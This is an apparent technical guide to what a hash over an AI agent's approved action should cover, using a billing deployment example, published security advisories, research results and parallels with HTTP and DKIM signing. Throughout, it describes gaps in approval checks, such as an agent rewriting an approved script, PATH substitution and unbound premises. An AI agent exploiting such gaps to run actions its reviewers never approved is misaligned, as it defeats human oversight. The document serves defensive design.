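# Choosing what an approved action's hash should cover

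## What an approval hash binds and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, for example by running commands, sending messages or moving money. Many systems that host agents ask a person to approve a consequential action before it runs. The action may run a second or a week after approval, and the agent, another program or a colleague can change it in the meantime. An approval hash guards against some of these changes. When the reviewer approves, the system computes a short fingerprint of a written description of the action. It computes the fingerprint again just before acting and refuses to proceed if the two differ.

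Suppose an agent on a build host, a machine used to build and release a company's software, proposes to deploy a new version of the billing service to production by running `./deploy.sh --service billing --env prod`. Trusted software that the agent cannot alter turns the proposal into a manifest, a structured description with named fields for the tool, its arguments and whatever else the designer chose to include. After a reviewer reads and approves the manifest, the system computes its hash and stores the result as the approval hash. It uses a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a short string and makes it infeasible to find two texts that produce the same string. Before running the command, a trusted component called the executor rebuilds the manifest from the command and its current environment and hashes it again. It runs the command only if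 the new hash matches the stored one.

The comparison works only if the same manifest always yields the same bytes, but two programs may write the same fields in a different order or with different spacing. Systems therefore put the manifest in a canonical form, one fixed way of writing it, before hashing it. HARP, a draft protocol for human approval of agent actions, sorts the field names and removes unnecessary whitespace.

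Designers agree on this sequence far more than on what goes into the manifest. The documentation for the ai-tool-guard software library, *Approval*, describes a hash over the tool's name and arguments. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) also includes the kind of effect, every target, the user, the session, the agent, the claimed origin of the request and its times of issue and expiry. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, gives a sample manifest for publishing a make-up quiz. It lists the course, the quiz, the students, the opening and closing times and a hash of the questions. It also lists two conditions, that no student has attempted the quiz yet and that nobody has published it. These conditions are premises, meaning facts outside the request that the approval assumes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) separates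 premises from the facts that the request itself states, such as its target and arguments.

### The same manifest, a different effect

Matching hashes establish that the manifest describing an action has not changed since the reviewer approved it, but the action's effect may have. Let E(m, s) be the effect, where m is the manifest and s is everything outside it, including files, settings, remote services, and the state of the world when the action runs. The reviewer approves m with some value s₀ in mind, but the action runs under the actual value at that time, s₁. The hash guarantees that m is the same in both cases but does not constrain s₁.

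Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, uses nearly the same notation, but with the agent's call in place of the manifest. There, s includes things like the search path for programs and the hooks in a code repository (scripts that run automatically at certain moments). In one entirely benign case, a developer approves `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a snapshot of selected changes, but the repository has a hook that first adds every changed file to the snapshot. The agent later issues exactly the approved command, and the commit includes edits to a scratch file that the developer never meant to save. This happened in 9 of 20 runs. Wang set up the repository for this purpose, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often it happens elsewhere.

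A manifest m under-binds when s has two possible values, s and s′, for which E(m, s) and E(m, s′) differ in a way that could change the reviewer's decision. If the executor always sets a variable to the same known constant, the manifest can safely omit that variable. Hashing is one of several ways to handle a dependency.

Over-binding is the opposite fault, in which two manifests m and m′ have different hashes but E(m, s) and E(m′, s) show no consequential difference. Raw text is a common cause. If the manifest contains the command as a single string, `./deploy.sh --env prod --service billing` fails to match the approved command, although the script treats the two identically. *CAVA* (2026) similarly notes that a prohibition that matches one wording may let through another with the same effect. One response is to describe the action at a higher level. *Faramesh* (2026), for example, gives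 two differently worded requests to deploy a payments service the same description and hash.

Under-binding can occur even when nothing changes after the approval. In the git case, the hook was already there when the developer approved the action, but the developer had a different s₀ in mind. Santos-Grueiro examined seventeen fixed security advisories from three agent products. In twelve, the approval never covered the effect, and nothing changed between the two. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. Seventeen published advisories cannot establish how common each kind is in use, but they do show that running the action immediately after approval would not solve the problem, because it would not have prevented the twelve.

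An ideal manifest would make the hash match in every situation in which a fully informed reviewer would still approve the billing deployment, and in no others. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) defines two similar properties for files in a code repository. A binding is sound if it includes every file that the configuration leads the run to read, and exact if it also includes no other file. Checking whether the run reads a file is easier than checking whether an edit to it would change the reviewer's decision, but it is less precise, because correcting a spelling mistake in a comment in an included file breaks even an exact binding.

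### Two manifests for one deployment

The outcome of the billing deployment depends on five things besides the arguments. Three other values vary from run to run but don't affect it.

| What can vary | At approval | What a change would do |
|---|---|---|
| Content of `deploy.sh` | the script as it stands | anything at all, since the script is the action |
| `PATH`, the list of directories that the system searches for programs | system directories first | a program that the script calls by name could be a different program |
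| `DEPLOY_CLUSTER`, the variable that selects the cluster | `prod-eu` | the service goes to another group of machines |
| Image tag `billing:release`, a movable label on a packaged build | points to version 4.2 | the script installs another build |
| Version now running | 4.1 | if a colleague has already installed 4.3, the upgrade becomes a downgrade |
| `TERM`, the terminal type | `xterm-256color` | the output loses its colours |
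| `TMPDIR`, the temporary directory | `/tmp/agent-7731` | scratch files go elsewhere |
| Request identifier | `req-20418` | the log entry has another label |

A narrow manifest for this command, with the same scope as ai-tool-guard's hash, would be:

```
{ "tool": "shell",
  "args": ["./deploy.sh", "--service", "billing", "--env", "prod"] }
```

A hash of the tool and its arguments may be enough when the arguments fully determine what the tool does. Here, it leaves all five dependencies in s. The agent can edit `deploy.sh` after the approval, perhaps to fix a bug, and the tool, arguments and hash will still match, so the executor will run a script that nobody approved. OpenClaw, a program for running agents, had this fault. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) reports that a caller could obtain approval for `sh ./script.sh`, rewrite the script and have the new content run under the old approval.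 GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026) reports that if the search path changed after approval, an approved command such as `tr` could start a different program.

OpenClaw has since widened what an approval binds. OpenClaw's *exec approvals* describes an approval that covers the working directory, the exact arguments, any environment variables in the request and, where applicable, the program's resolved location. The software also tries to bind one script file. OpenClaw's *exec approvals advanced* adds that if the software cannot identify exactly one such file for a command of this type, it refuses to run the command. These bindings would deal with much of what can go wrong on the build host, but they would not cover the image tag or the running version, which are not on that host.

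So a cautious designer might put in everything within reach:

```
{ "tool": "shell",
  "args": ["./deploy.sh", "--service", "billing", "--env", "prod"],
  "script_sha256": "9f1c...",
  "env": { "PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin",
           "DEPLOY_CLUSTER": "prod-eu",
           "TERM": "xterm-256color",
           "TMPDIR": "/tmp/agent-7731" },
  "image_sha256": "41ab...",
  "running_version": "4.1",
  "request_id": "req-20418" }
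```

The manifest now includes all five dependencies, but the command will rarely run because the hash also covers values that change between approval and execution. `TERM` differs because the agent proposed the command from an interactive session, while the executor is a background service with no terminal. The temporary directory is new for each session. If the network drops and the agent tries again, the request has a new identifier. Any one of these changes the hash, and the reviewer has to approve the same deployment again. Developers can easily cause this problem by accident. HARP's hash, for instance, covers every field present except the hash itself, including optional metadata, so a developer who adds a timestamp for logging also makes the approval depend on it.

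A manifest's length is a poor guide to its safety. A manifest that copies the whole environment but leaves out the script's hash will block the deployment if the terminal type changes, yet still let a rewritten script run.

### Why no fixed list of fields will do

A standard list of what to bind would not suit every action. Binding the script, the search path and the cluster variable while leaving out the terminal type is right only for this script. Another script might prompt for a final confirmation only when `TERM` names an interactive terminal, so the terminal type would matter there. An email has no search path worth binding, but its list of recipients matters a great deal.

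Even for a single action, including a field in the hash and leaving it out can each give the wrong result. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes a refund of £80 when its limit is £100. While the refund waits, the limit may fall to £90, which still permits the refund, or to £50, which does not. A manifest that includes the limit's exact value stops the refund in both cases, while one that omits it lets the refund through in both. The system needs to check whether £80 is within the current limit when the refund runs.

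A rule that uses only an action's recorded fields cannot distinguish two runs whose fields are identical, even if only one should be allowed. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two runs of a package installation. In one, the package manager only starts processes. In the other, a script that an attacker controls also writes a file, and the policy requires a fresh approval for that. The rule must allow both runs with the same probability, but the correct probability is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Randomising only spreads the error between them. The solution is to record something that differs between the runs or, failing that, to treat both as the worse case.

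Zhang and colleagues also measured how much extra information helps identify an action's effects in advance, using 111 approvals that they paired with traces of what then ran. In 40 of them, the explicit fields of the approval omitted at least one type of effect that occurred. General knowledge of what each command does reduced this to 17, and configuration files available before the run reduced it to 13. The measure is lenient because it sorts effects into only six classes, such as "file" and "network". A record that covers network access counts as complete no matter which machine the command contacts, though a reviewer would often care which.

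Working out what the hash should cover takes a lot of work, even for one known action. Hossen audited 30 candidate lists of the files that an approved file depends on, kept 8 unchanged, corrected 12 and excluded 10, seven of them because the list could not be completed. Hossen also asked two coding agents to produce such bindings. They computed the digest correctly in 61 of 62 records but chose up to five different sets of files for the same task.

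### Two rates of error

Since no manifest will be ideal for long, a designer needs to know how far a given one falls short, in each direction:

- missed-change rate = missed changes ÷ consequential changes
- spurious-mismatch rate = spurious mismatches ÷ attempted runs without a consequential change

A missed change is a consequential change after approval that the executor's checks do not catch. A spurious mismatch is a refusal to run over a change that was not consequential. The missed-change rate is a share of the attempts where something consequential changed, and the spurious-mismatch rate is a share of the attempts where nothing consequential did. Suppose the company attempts 200 approved deployments in a year, and something consequential changes before 10 of them. The executor stops 8 of the 10 and lets 2 through, a missed-change rate of 20%. It also stops 57 of the other 190, a spurious-mismatch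 rate of 30%. Only 8 of the 65 refusals, about one in eight, had a good reason. Wherever consequential changes are rare, even a modest spurious-mismatch rate will make most refusals spurious, and reviewers come to expect that. A low missed-change rate also does not prove that a manifest is sound, because it leaves out cases like the git hook, where the effect was wrong from the start and there was no change to miss.

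A system can easily avoid either releasing unsafe actions or stopping safe ones if it ignores the other error. In controlled tests by Lyu and colleagues, a system with no check released every action, safe or unsafe, and a system that abandoned the plan on any change of version released none. Their method made neither error. The tests repeated fifteen hand-written cases many times, and the method applied the same rules that defined the right answers. The results are evidence that the two kinds of error can be separated, but they do not estimate how often either would occur in practice.

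Hossen's figures come from 5,251 commits (saved changes) in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed a file that the approved run reads, and in 296 of those 542 (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same. A standing approval, which also covers later actions, would have stayed valid through all 296 if it were tied to that file's hash alone. An approval tied to a hash of the whole repository would have lapsed at all 296, but also at the 4,709 commits that changed nothing the run reads. One tied to a hash of only the files the run reads would have lapsed at about one commit in ten.

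These shares are only proxies for the two rates, because they count commits rather than changes and runs, and because some of the 542 edits will have been trivial. The shares also vary widely by type of file. The single hash missed 1 commit in 24 for workflow files that a generator writes, but 145 of 184 for files that decide what a release installs, as in the billing deployment.

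## Deciding how to treat each dependency

A designer has to write the first version of a manifest before there are any runs to estimate the two error rates from. The designer first lists everything that can change what the action does, then separates what is stated in the request from what is only assumed, and picks a treatment for each item.

### Finding the dependencies

The quickest place to look is the tool's schema, which lists the parameters it accepts, their types and often their default values. Defaults are easy to miss because a call that leaves out a parameter still runs with some value for it. If a deployment tool restarts three servers at a time by default and an upgrade raises that to thirty, an approved call that omits the number will now restart thirty at a time under the same hash. The software that builds the manifest should therefore write the defaults into it.

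A schema covers only what the caller passes to the tool. The billing deployment goes through a general shell tool, whose schema shows a command and its arguments but none of the other five dependencies. The tool's written description may not help either, since its author can forget things or hide them. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool whose description mentions only writing text to a file, but whose code also sends the length of the text to a metrics service.

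Tool authors can declare which resources a tool reads and writes, as well as its parameters. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office and online shop in which every tool has such a list, called a footprint. The tool that changes a calendar entry reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, while the one that searches the calendar reads `event:*`. An argument whose value isn't known yet becomes a wildcard. A footprint for the billing deployment might include a write to `cluster:{DEPLOY_CLUSTER}/billing`. If the call doesn't set that variable, the entry becomes `cluster:*/billing`, and the designer can see that the arguments alone don't determine where the service is deployed.

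Footprints take little effort to write, but they are only as reliable as the people who write them. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote both the tools and their footprints, so the two agree. Ordinary tools rarely come with anything so detailed. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a server mark a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, but under its specification these marks are advisory. Kovalenko and Redchych cite Trofimov and Novikov, who took a census of 98,291 registered tools and found the marks widespread but too coarse to show what a call does.

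Analysing the tool's code doesn't depend on anyone's declarations. Adam and colleagues built an analyser for tools written in Rust. It follows data through the code without running it and lists the file and network operations that the data can reach. For the file-writing tool, it reports that the text reaches both a file and the network, which exposes the hidden metrics. But the analyser has to allow for every possible run. When the file's path arrives as an argument, the tool could write anywhere, so a policy that permits writes only in one folder has to reject the tool.

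Adam and colleagues compared analysis alone with analysis combined with a check on each operation as it happens. They replayed three recorded scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful variant. Analysis alone blocked all three harmful variants and one harmless one, while the combination blocked only the harmful ones. Six cases show that the combination can work, but they are too few to show how often it would. The analyser also can't follow shell commands, databases or web services, and Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript, which many tools are written in. If the tool runs on someone else's server, its code may not be available at all. For `deploy.sh`, analysing the shell tool would show only that the tool starts other programs.

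A trial run finds more of the dependencies in a script like this. The designer runs the script in a test environment while other software records the files it opens, the programs it starts and the machines it contacts. Adam and colleagues use a related setup as a safeguard. Their prototype runs shell commands on a temporary layer of the file system, checks the writes when the command ends, and sends network requests through a local filter. Because a temporary layer can block file changes but can't undo a request that has reached an outside service, a trial of the billing deployment needs a test cluster.

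Traces can also miss dependencies. A program receives its environment variables when it starts and then reads them from memory, so a trace of its system calls won't show which ones it used. To find out, the designer has to vary them and compare the results. A trace also covers only the path that the program took. If `deploy.sh` converts the database only when it upgrades from a version older than 4.0, a trace of an upgrade from version 4.1 won't include the database.

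Code analysis tends to list too many dependencies and a trace too few, so it makes sense to use both and to check most carefully the items that appear in only one. It is also worth writing down what common commands do. That knowledge accounted for most of the improvement that Zhang and colleagues measured when they added information to the explicit fields of an approval.

### What the request states and what it assumes

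Santos-Grueiro distinguishes between what a request states and its premises, and the executor can't check both kinds of item on the resulting list in the same way. The request for the billing deployment names the script, the service and the environment. It assumes that the script still has the content it had at approval, that `billing:release` points to version 4.2, and that version 4.1 is running.

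The executor checks the stated facts by comparing the proposed call with the approved one, since it has both. To check a premise, it must consult the system that holds the current fact, which here means the file system, the store of packaged builds or the cluster. The agent must not supply the answer. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the agent can pass along an approval's identifier but can't supply or alter the evidence for that approval.

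Whether a value is part of the request or a premise depends partly on how it reaches the action. `DEPLOY_CLUSTER` is part of the request if the agent sets it in the call, but a premise if the script inherits it from the host. Santos-Grueiro counts the environment as part of the request in one advisory and the search path as a premise in another. A designer doesn't need to settle every borderline case as long as some check covers the value.

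The seventeen advisories Santos-Grueiro examined concern OpenClaw and two coding agents, Cursor and Claude Code. In the twelve where nothing had changed, the products mostly failed to bind parts of the request itself. In six of these, the program or its arguments differed from what the approval had displayed or recorded. Three involved the wrong directory or machine, and one involved a changed environment. In the last two, the product ran a different version of an approved plugin, or scripts from a folder the user had not trusted. The other five advisories involved a change to a script, the search path, a link that stood for the working directory, the settings entry that starts a tool server, or the policy under which the user had approved the action.

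Each fix checks a single fact, usually at execution. Most compare the arguments, directory, machine or version with those approved, or make the approval record or display more of these details. Only three of the seventeen check the kind of premise that a designer has to list for the particular action. They test whether the script matches a snapshot taken at approval, whether the program's name still leads to the same program, and whether the working directory is a link. The other fourteen concern facts that Santos-Grueiro's scheme requires for every action.

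That split suggests that designers can handle the request with a general rule, binding everything stated in it and showing it in full, and save their judgement for the premises. The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern OpenClaw and the classification is Santos-Grueiro's own.

### Six treatments

Binding a value exactly means putting it in the manifest unchanged, so that any difference at execution causes a refusal. This suits values that matter and rarely change for innocent reasons. For something long, such as the content of `deploy.sh`, the manifest can contain a short hash of the content (a digest) instead.

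If people or programs write the same thing in several ways, the designer can hash a normalised form. For example, software can turn the billing command's options into named fields before hashing, so that their order doesn't affect the hash. Someone has to know which differences are safe to ignore, because a careless conversion can give two different actions the same hash. Swapping the file names in a command that copies one file over another, for instance, changes which file is overwritten.

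The executor can set a dependency to a known constant. For example, it might start every command with `PATH=/usr/bin:/bin`, whatever the agent's own session contains. The reviewer then doesn't have to see the value, and the hash doesn't have to cover it, unless the executor's settings can change. If an administrator changes them while an approval is pending, the approved action changes too. To catch such changes, the manifest can include a version number for those settings.

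Rechecking replaces a value with a condition. The manifest for the billing deployment can require the running version to be lower than 4.2, instead of exactly 4.1, and the executor tests this just before it acts. If a colleague has installed 4.1.1 since the approval, the upgrade still makes sense and goes ahead, but it stops if they have installed 4.3. The hash covers the condition, so the agent can't loosen it after the approval.

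A range suits a value that the agent or tool will set only when the action runs. The reviewer might approve a deployment to between three and six servers, and the executor then checks that the actual number is within those limits. Like a recheck, a range replaces an exact match with a test, but it tests the action itself rather than the state of the world.

Finally, the designer can leave a dependency out and let it vary. This is right for the terminal type and the request identifier in the billing deployment. It helps to note the reason briefly, because otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

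The treatments can be combined. For example, the manifest can bind the digest of the build that `billing:release` points to, and the executor can make the script install by that digest instead of the label. Moving the label then does not affect the deployment.

### Choosing between them

The designer should first ask whether any value of the dependency, including one an attacker would choose, could change the reviewer's decision. If not, the designer leaves the dependency out of the hash.

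For the remaining dependencies, it helps to know how often each changes harmlessly, because even low rates can combine to cause many unnecessary refusals. Suppose a manifest binds five values exactly, and each changes harmlessly before 5% of runs, independently of the others. The executor will refuse 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the runs in which nothing consequential changed. With ten such values, it will refuse about 40%.

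Binding an approval to a narrower fact can reduce unnecessary refusals. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the approval depended on the version number of a whole record, and changes to a field the agent had not read caused sixteen refusals across five models. In another, nine harmless cases failed a check against a counter shared by a whole service. All nine passed when the check covered only the facts relevant to the action.

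The designer also has to ask who can change a dependency, because even one that rarely changes could be changed deliberately right after approval. The company may revise `deploy.sh` twice a month, but the agent can edit it seconds after the approval. An outsider may also be able to influence some values through text that the agent reads. Values that the agent or an outsider can affect in these ways need a control, even if they rarely change. If only a trusted release team can change a value, a looser treatment may be enough.

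The choice also depends on what the reviewer can assess. Few people can tell from a search path that an agent can write to its first directory, and nobody can judge a script from its digest. Binding such a value keeps it as it was at approval, but it may already have been wrong, as the git hook was. The manifest should show something the reviewer can assess, such as the lines of `deploy.sh` changed since the last deployment. If that isn't possible, it is better not to make the decision depend on the reviewer.

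The next question is whether the executor can fix the value. Fixing it causes no mismatches and takes none of the reviewer's attention, so it is usually the best choice when possible. This question comes late because the earlier answers show whether one constant would be right for every run. If the company also deploys to a cluster in the United States, fixing `DEPLOY_CLUSTER` at `prod-eu` would break its deployments there. The choice of cluster is a decision the reviewer can understand, so it belongs in the manifest.

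For the billing deployment, the answers lead to this assignment:

| Dependency | What settles it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Service and environment | the reviewer decides on them, and their order is irrelevant | bind a normalised form |
| Content of `deploy.sh` | the agent can edit it | bind the digest exactly |
| `PATH` | reviewers can't judge it, and one value serves every run | fix it |
| `DEPLOY_CLUSTER` | the right value differs between deployments | bind it exactly |
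| Image tag `billing:release` | the label can move to another build | bind the build's digest and install by it |
| Version now running | colleagues change it for good reasons | recheck that it is lower than 4.2 |
| `TERM`, `TMPDIR`, request identifier | no value would change the decision | leave them out |

The executor will still reject this deployment after someone corrects a comment in `deploy.sh`, but that inconvenience is reasonable because the agent can rewrite the file.

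Sometimes the designer can't complete the list. If a command downloads a script and immediately runs it, there is no script for the reviewer to examine or for the manifest to bind. The system should then offer no approval and ask for a narrower action, perhaps downloading the script first and requesting approval to run the saved copy. OpenClaw already refuses some commands for this reason. Chio, a program that controls agents' tool calls, has a similar rule for payments in its *approval.rs*. An operator can require human approval above a certain amount, and Chio then denies any request that has no amount, without asking anyone.

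The alternative is to ask for approval of the worst case. When their analyser can't classify an operation, Adam and colleagues suggest either rejecting the tool or recording a very broad effect. A reviewer who reads "may change anything on the build host" can at least refuse knowing the risk. Adam and colleagues also expect users to switch off blanket restrictions that stop them from working, so a system that often blocks actions instead of offering them for approval needs to provide narrower tools for the same jobs.

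### What published approval designs hash

Existing software for agents reflects different answers to these questions. Bernstein, a program for supervising agents, uses one of the widest hashes. As its *Approval cards v2* describes, it shows the reviewer a card and hashes everything on it. ai-tool-guard and Chio hash the call and little more.

| Design | In the hash | Outside the hash |
|---|---|---|
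| ai-tool-guard | tool name, arguments | lifetime of the approval (five minutes by default) |
| Chio | server, tool name, arguments, any record of the intended transaction | request identifier, approver, agent, expiry (one hour at most) |
| Bernstein | tool name, digest of the arguments, the agent's stated reasoning, estimated impact, undo procedure, expiry | time of the decision, which the software compares with the expiry |

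Copying Bernstein's fields into an executor like the one on the build host would cause many spurious mismatches, because the agent might explain the same deployment in different words on a second attempt and change the hash. Bernstein avoids this because it doesn't rebuild the card from current conditions. It requires the reviewer's decision to include the card's hash, then looks for that hash among the cards it has issued. Including everything on the screen makes sense there because the aim is to prove later what the reviewer was told, but an executor that recomputes the hash before acting needs a shorter list of fields.

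One of these designs includes the expiry time in the hash, as do Kodathala and colleagues, and the other two leave it out. Either can work, because an expiry time is a limit that the executor compares with the clock. In Chio, the approver signs a token containing the expiry time, the request identifier and the hash, and the software checks each separately. The software can then report the specific problem, such as an expired token or different parameters, which can't be determined from a hash mismatch alone.

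ai-tool-guard has a feature that complicates the comparison. The reviewer can edit the arguments while approving the call, but the token's hash describes the original ones. An executor that compared the edited call with that hash would refuse exactly what the reviewer had asked for. A design that allows edits has to compute a new hash over the final arguments.

None of the three has a field for the contents of a file named in the arguments, so rewriting `deploy.sh` would not change any of these hashes. A designer who can't change the approval software can sometimes work around this by adding the approval's premises to the action's arguments. A deployment tool might accept the script's digest and the highest running version it may replace, and refuse to proceed if either check fails. Even the narrowest hash in the table would then cover both premises.

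Some widely used frameworks check less than this. Santos-Grueiro found that the approval component of LangChain, a library for building agents, matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list. OpenHands, a coding agent, runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rereads outside conditions when the tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up the approval decision by the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments.

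### How web and email signatures handle the same choice

This problem arose in message signing long before there were agents to supervise. A web request often passes through proxies, programs that relay it and may reorder its fields, change letter case or add a record of the route. A signature over the raw bytes would fail after any of these changes. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), the internet standard for signing parts of a web message, therefore lets the signer choose which components to cover and defines a canonical form for each.

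"HTTP Message Signatures" (RFC 9421) requires each application to specify the message components that its signatures must cover. It gives no universal list because applications disagree about which parts of a message matter, which makes it "impractical to strictly define what constitutes a safe change versus an unsafe one".

Backman and colleagues advise signing as much of a message as the application allows and trusting only the signed parts. The receiver can also remove unsigned sensitive parts before processing the message, much as an executor clears every environment variable that the manifest doesn't name. The main exceptions are fields that proxies routinely rewrite, such as `Via` and `Forwarded`, which signatures should normally leave out. Where software rewrites only part of a component, the signer can sign smaller pieces of it. For example, an application that changes some of the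 parameters in a web address can sign the others individually.

Several of the standard's details apply directly to manifests:

- A signature doesn't cover the content of a message directly. It covers a field that contains the content's digest. If the receiver checks only the signature, an attacker can replace the content and leave the digest alone. The executor likewise has to compute `script_sha256` from the file on disk. If it copies the value from the approved manifest, the two will always match.
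- Normalising can merge things that differ. Two header lines, `a, b` and `c`, combine into `a, b, c`, which is also what a single line `a, b, c` produces. Some applications treat the two messages differently, so the standard includes an option that encodes each line separately.
- The receiver must have access to every value that the signature covers. A server behind a proxy that changes the address needs to know the original address. The wide manifest for the billing deployment broke this rule by including the agent's terminal type.

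DKIM lets the owner of an internet domain sign the email it sends. In *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011) specify a signature over a hash of "some or all of the message". They expect the signature to survive relaying because relays "typically make no substantive change to the message content". But a mailing list that adds a footer to the signed text breaks the signature, even though the sender's own words are intact. A signer can avoid this by limiting how much of the body the hash covers, but Crocker and colleagues list misuse of that limit among the security risks.

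DKIM tolerates broken signatures better than an approval system does. A receiver doesn't have to reject a message because a signature fails. A message can also have several signatures, so the mailing list can add its own after making its changes. The executor on the build host, by contrast, stops the deployment at any mismatch. A value that other software routinely rewrites therefore does more harm in an approval hash than in an email signature.

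*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), a proposed successor to DKIM, deals with rewriting more directly. Each signer hashes the message as it currently stands, and systems that alter the message describe their changes. An earlier draft, IETF's *DKIM2 Signatures* (2026), calls these descriptions "recipes". An approval system could do the same with a trusted gateway that replaces `billing:release` with the digest of a build. The gateway would record the replacement and the executor would check the record, so the hash could still cover the image. The agent could not be allowed to write these records, because it could then describe any change as routine.

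## Commands: arguments, environment variables, programs and files

The text of a shell command only partly determines what the command does. Its effect also depends on the working directory, the program that the command name resolves to, the contents of any script it runs, its environment variables, and the libraries and configuration that the program loads. Harmless changes are much more frequent in some of these than in others, so no single treatment will suit them all.

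OpenClaw is a useful example because its documentation covers each of these dependencies. Its central program, the gateway, can run a command on its own machine or send it to a paired machine, called a node. According to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, commands on either machine run without approval by default, so the bindings below matter only after an administrator turns on approvals.

### Arguments belong in a list

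A program receives its arguments as separate strings. When a person types a command, the shell splits the line into those strings, and quotation marks affect where it splits. `rm "old backup"` deletes one file with a space in its name, while `rm old backup` deletes two files. A manifest that joins the arguments with spaces contains `rm old backup` in both cases, so an approval for one would cover the other. Recording the arguments as a list, such as `["rm", "old backup"]`, distinguishes the two commands.

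OpenClaw uses both forms. An administrator can write a rule that allows a program only when its arguments fit a pattern, and OpenClaw compares the pattern with the arguments joined by single spaces. When it saves a person's approval as a rule, it marks the boundaries between arguments with an internal separator, so only the exact list matches.

A list loses this advantage if one of its items is a command line. In `["sh", "-c", "rm *.log"]`, a shell interprets the last item and replaces `*.log` with the names of the files that match at that moment. If another log file has appeared since the approval, the command deletes that too. The tool can avoid this by expanding the pattern before the review and putting the file names in the manifest. For a few text filters that can run without approval, such as `head` and `wc`, OpenClaw passes every argument as literal text, so nothing expands.

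An argument can also name a file that contains further instructions. `wc --files0-from=list` counts the words in whichever files `list` names, so the same arguments can read different files if `list` changes. OpenClaw refuses this option for its text filters. If an approved command used it, the manifest would also need a digest of `list`.

Requiring an exact match on the argument list suits a general shell tool, because its designer can't know which differences each program ignores. This causes few problems when the executor runs a stored command. If an agent proposes the same command again with its options in another order, though, the match fails and the command needs a new approval.

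For a known script such as `deploy.sh`, named fields avoid that problem. The executor should then build the argument list from those fields instead of passing on the agent's text. Otherwise the manifest builder and the script both parse the options, and they may parse them differently. Given `--env staging --env prod`, the manifest might show `prod` while the script uses `staging`.

### The working directory

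A relative name such as `./deploy.sh` refers to a different file in each working directory. Many programs also look for configuration in the directory where they start, as git does when it finds a repository's hooks. The manifest should therefore contain the working directory's full path, with any links resolved. OpenClaw accepts relative directories and interprets them from the session's default directory, so a manifest that contained only `.` could match in two sessions with different default directories. OpenClaw binds the directory to the approval, and its Mac app checks it again just before starting the command.

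An exact path match works well when a project stays in one place. Some systems give each agent session a fresh copy of the project in a new temporary directory, so the path changes every time. The executor can avoid those mismatches by always putting the project in a directory it chooses, such as `/srv/deploy`. The manifest could then identify the saved version to put there.

If the hash covers the working directory's path, the command starts in the right directory, but anyone with write access can still change the files there.

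### Which program runs

The first word of a command may be a full path, such as `/usr/bin/tar`, or a bare name that the system looks up in the directories on `PATH`. The lookup can find a different program at execution than at approval if `PATH` has changed or if someone has put another `tar` in an earlier directory. A full path avoids the lookup, but someone may still replace the file at that path.

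On the gateway, OpenClaw looks up the program before the review and again just before launch, and refuses to run the command if the result differs. It compares only the resolved path for a protected program, but also compares a hash of the file for a writable one. If an administrator installs a security update to `tar` while an approval is pending, the command can still run because the path is the same. This assumes that anyone who can replace a protected program can be trusted. The agent might be able to replace a writable program, so checking the hash is worthwhile even though it also causes refusals after harmless updates.

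Windows offers administrators a similar choice in App Control for Business, a feature that decides which programs may run. A rule can identify a program by its hash, its publisher or its path:

- A hash rule identifies one exact file, so the administrator needs a new rule after every update.
- A publisher rule relies on the certificate that signed the program. It survives updates, and it can also require a minimum version so that nobody can bring back an old, vulnerable one. In its broadest form, it trusts everything that the publisher signs.
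- A path rule also survives updates, but it is only as strong as the folder's permissions. By default, Windows checks when the program runs that only administrators can write to that location.

The last check resembles OpenClaw's distinction between protected and writable programs. In both cases, a path is enough to identify something only if the people or programs being restricted can't change what is at that path.

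A manifest that contains only a program's resolved path can't distinguish two Python virtual environments that share an interpreter. Each environment is a folder with its own libraries, and its `python3` is often a link to a shared interpreter. Python uses the path that started it to find libraries, so the same interpreter can load different libraries depending on which link started it. OpenClaw starts the program through the link, as the command requested, and separately checks that the link still leads to the same file.

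Many commands also start one program through another. For example, `timeout 60 python3 report.py` runs `timeout`, which starts `python3`. OpenClaw binds both programs, although an earlier edition of its documentation did not list such checks. On a node, the protection is weaker for programs inside a shell command. OpenClaw records their identity only when the approved command reaches the node, so it can't detect a replacement made while the reviewer was deciding.

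These checks also don't cover every program that a script calls while running. If `deploy.sh` calls `tar` by name, the shell searches for `tar` at that point, using the `PATH` it was given. Controlling `PATH` is usually more practical than listing every program a script might call.

### The content of scripts

The billing manifest binds `deploy.sh` by an exact digest, since software can't reliably tell a harmless edit from a harmful one. How often a revision invalidates an approval depends on how long the approval waits. Suppose the company revises `deploy.sh` twice a month, at random times. OpenClaw's pending approvals expire after 30 minutes by default, according to its documentation. A wait of that length would include a revision about 0.14% of the time (24 × 0.5 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.0014), so the digest would cause almost no trouble in a live session. If approvals sat in a queue for a week, the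 figure would rise to about 37%, which could make the digest a nuisance.

If long waits are unavoidable, a publisher-style rule may help. The release team could sign each version of the script, and the manifest could name the team's key instead of a digest. Correcting a comment in the script would then no longer block the deployment. But the reviewer would also be approving any other revision that the team signed before the command ran.

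The executor must run the same content it checked. Bash reads a script in pieces as it runs, so an edit made after the check, even during the run, can still take effect. The executor can prevent this by copying the script to a directory that the agent can't write to, then hashing and running the copy. A script that uses its own location to find neighbouring files may need adjusting.

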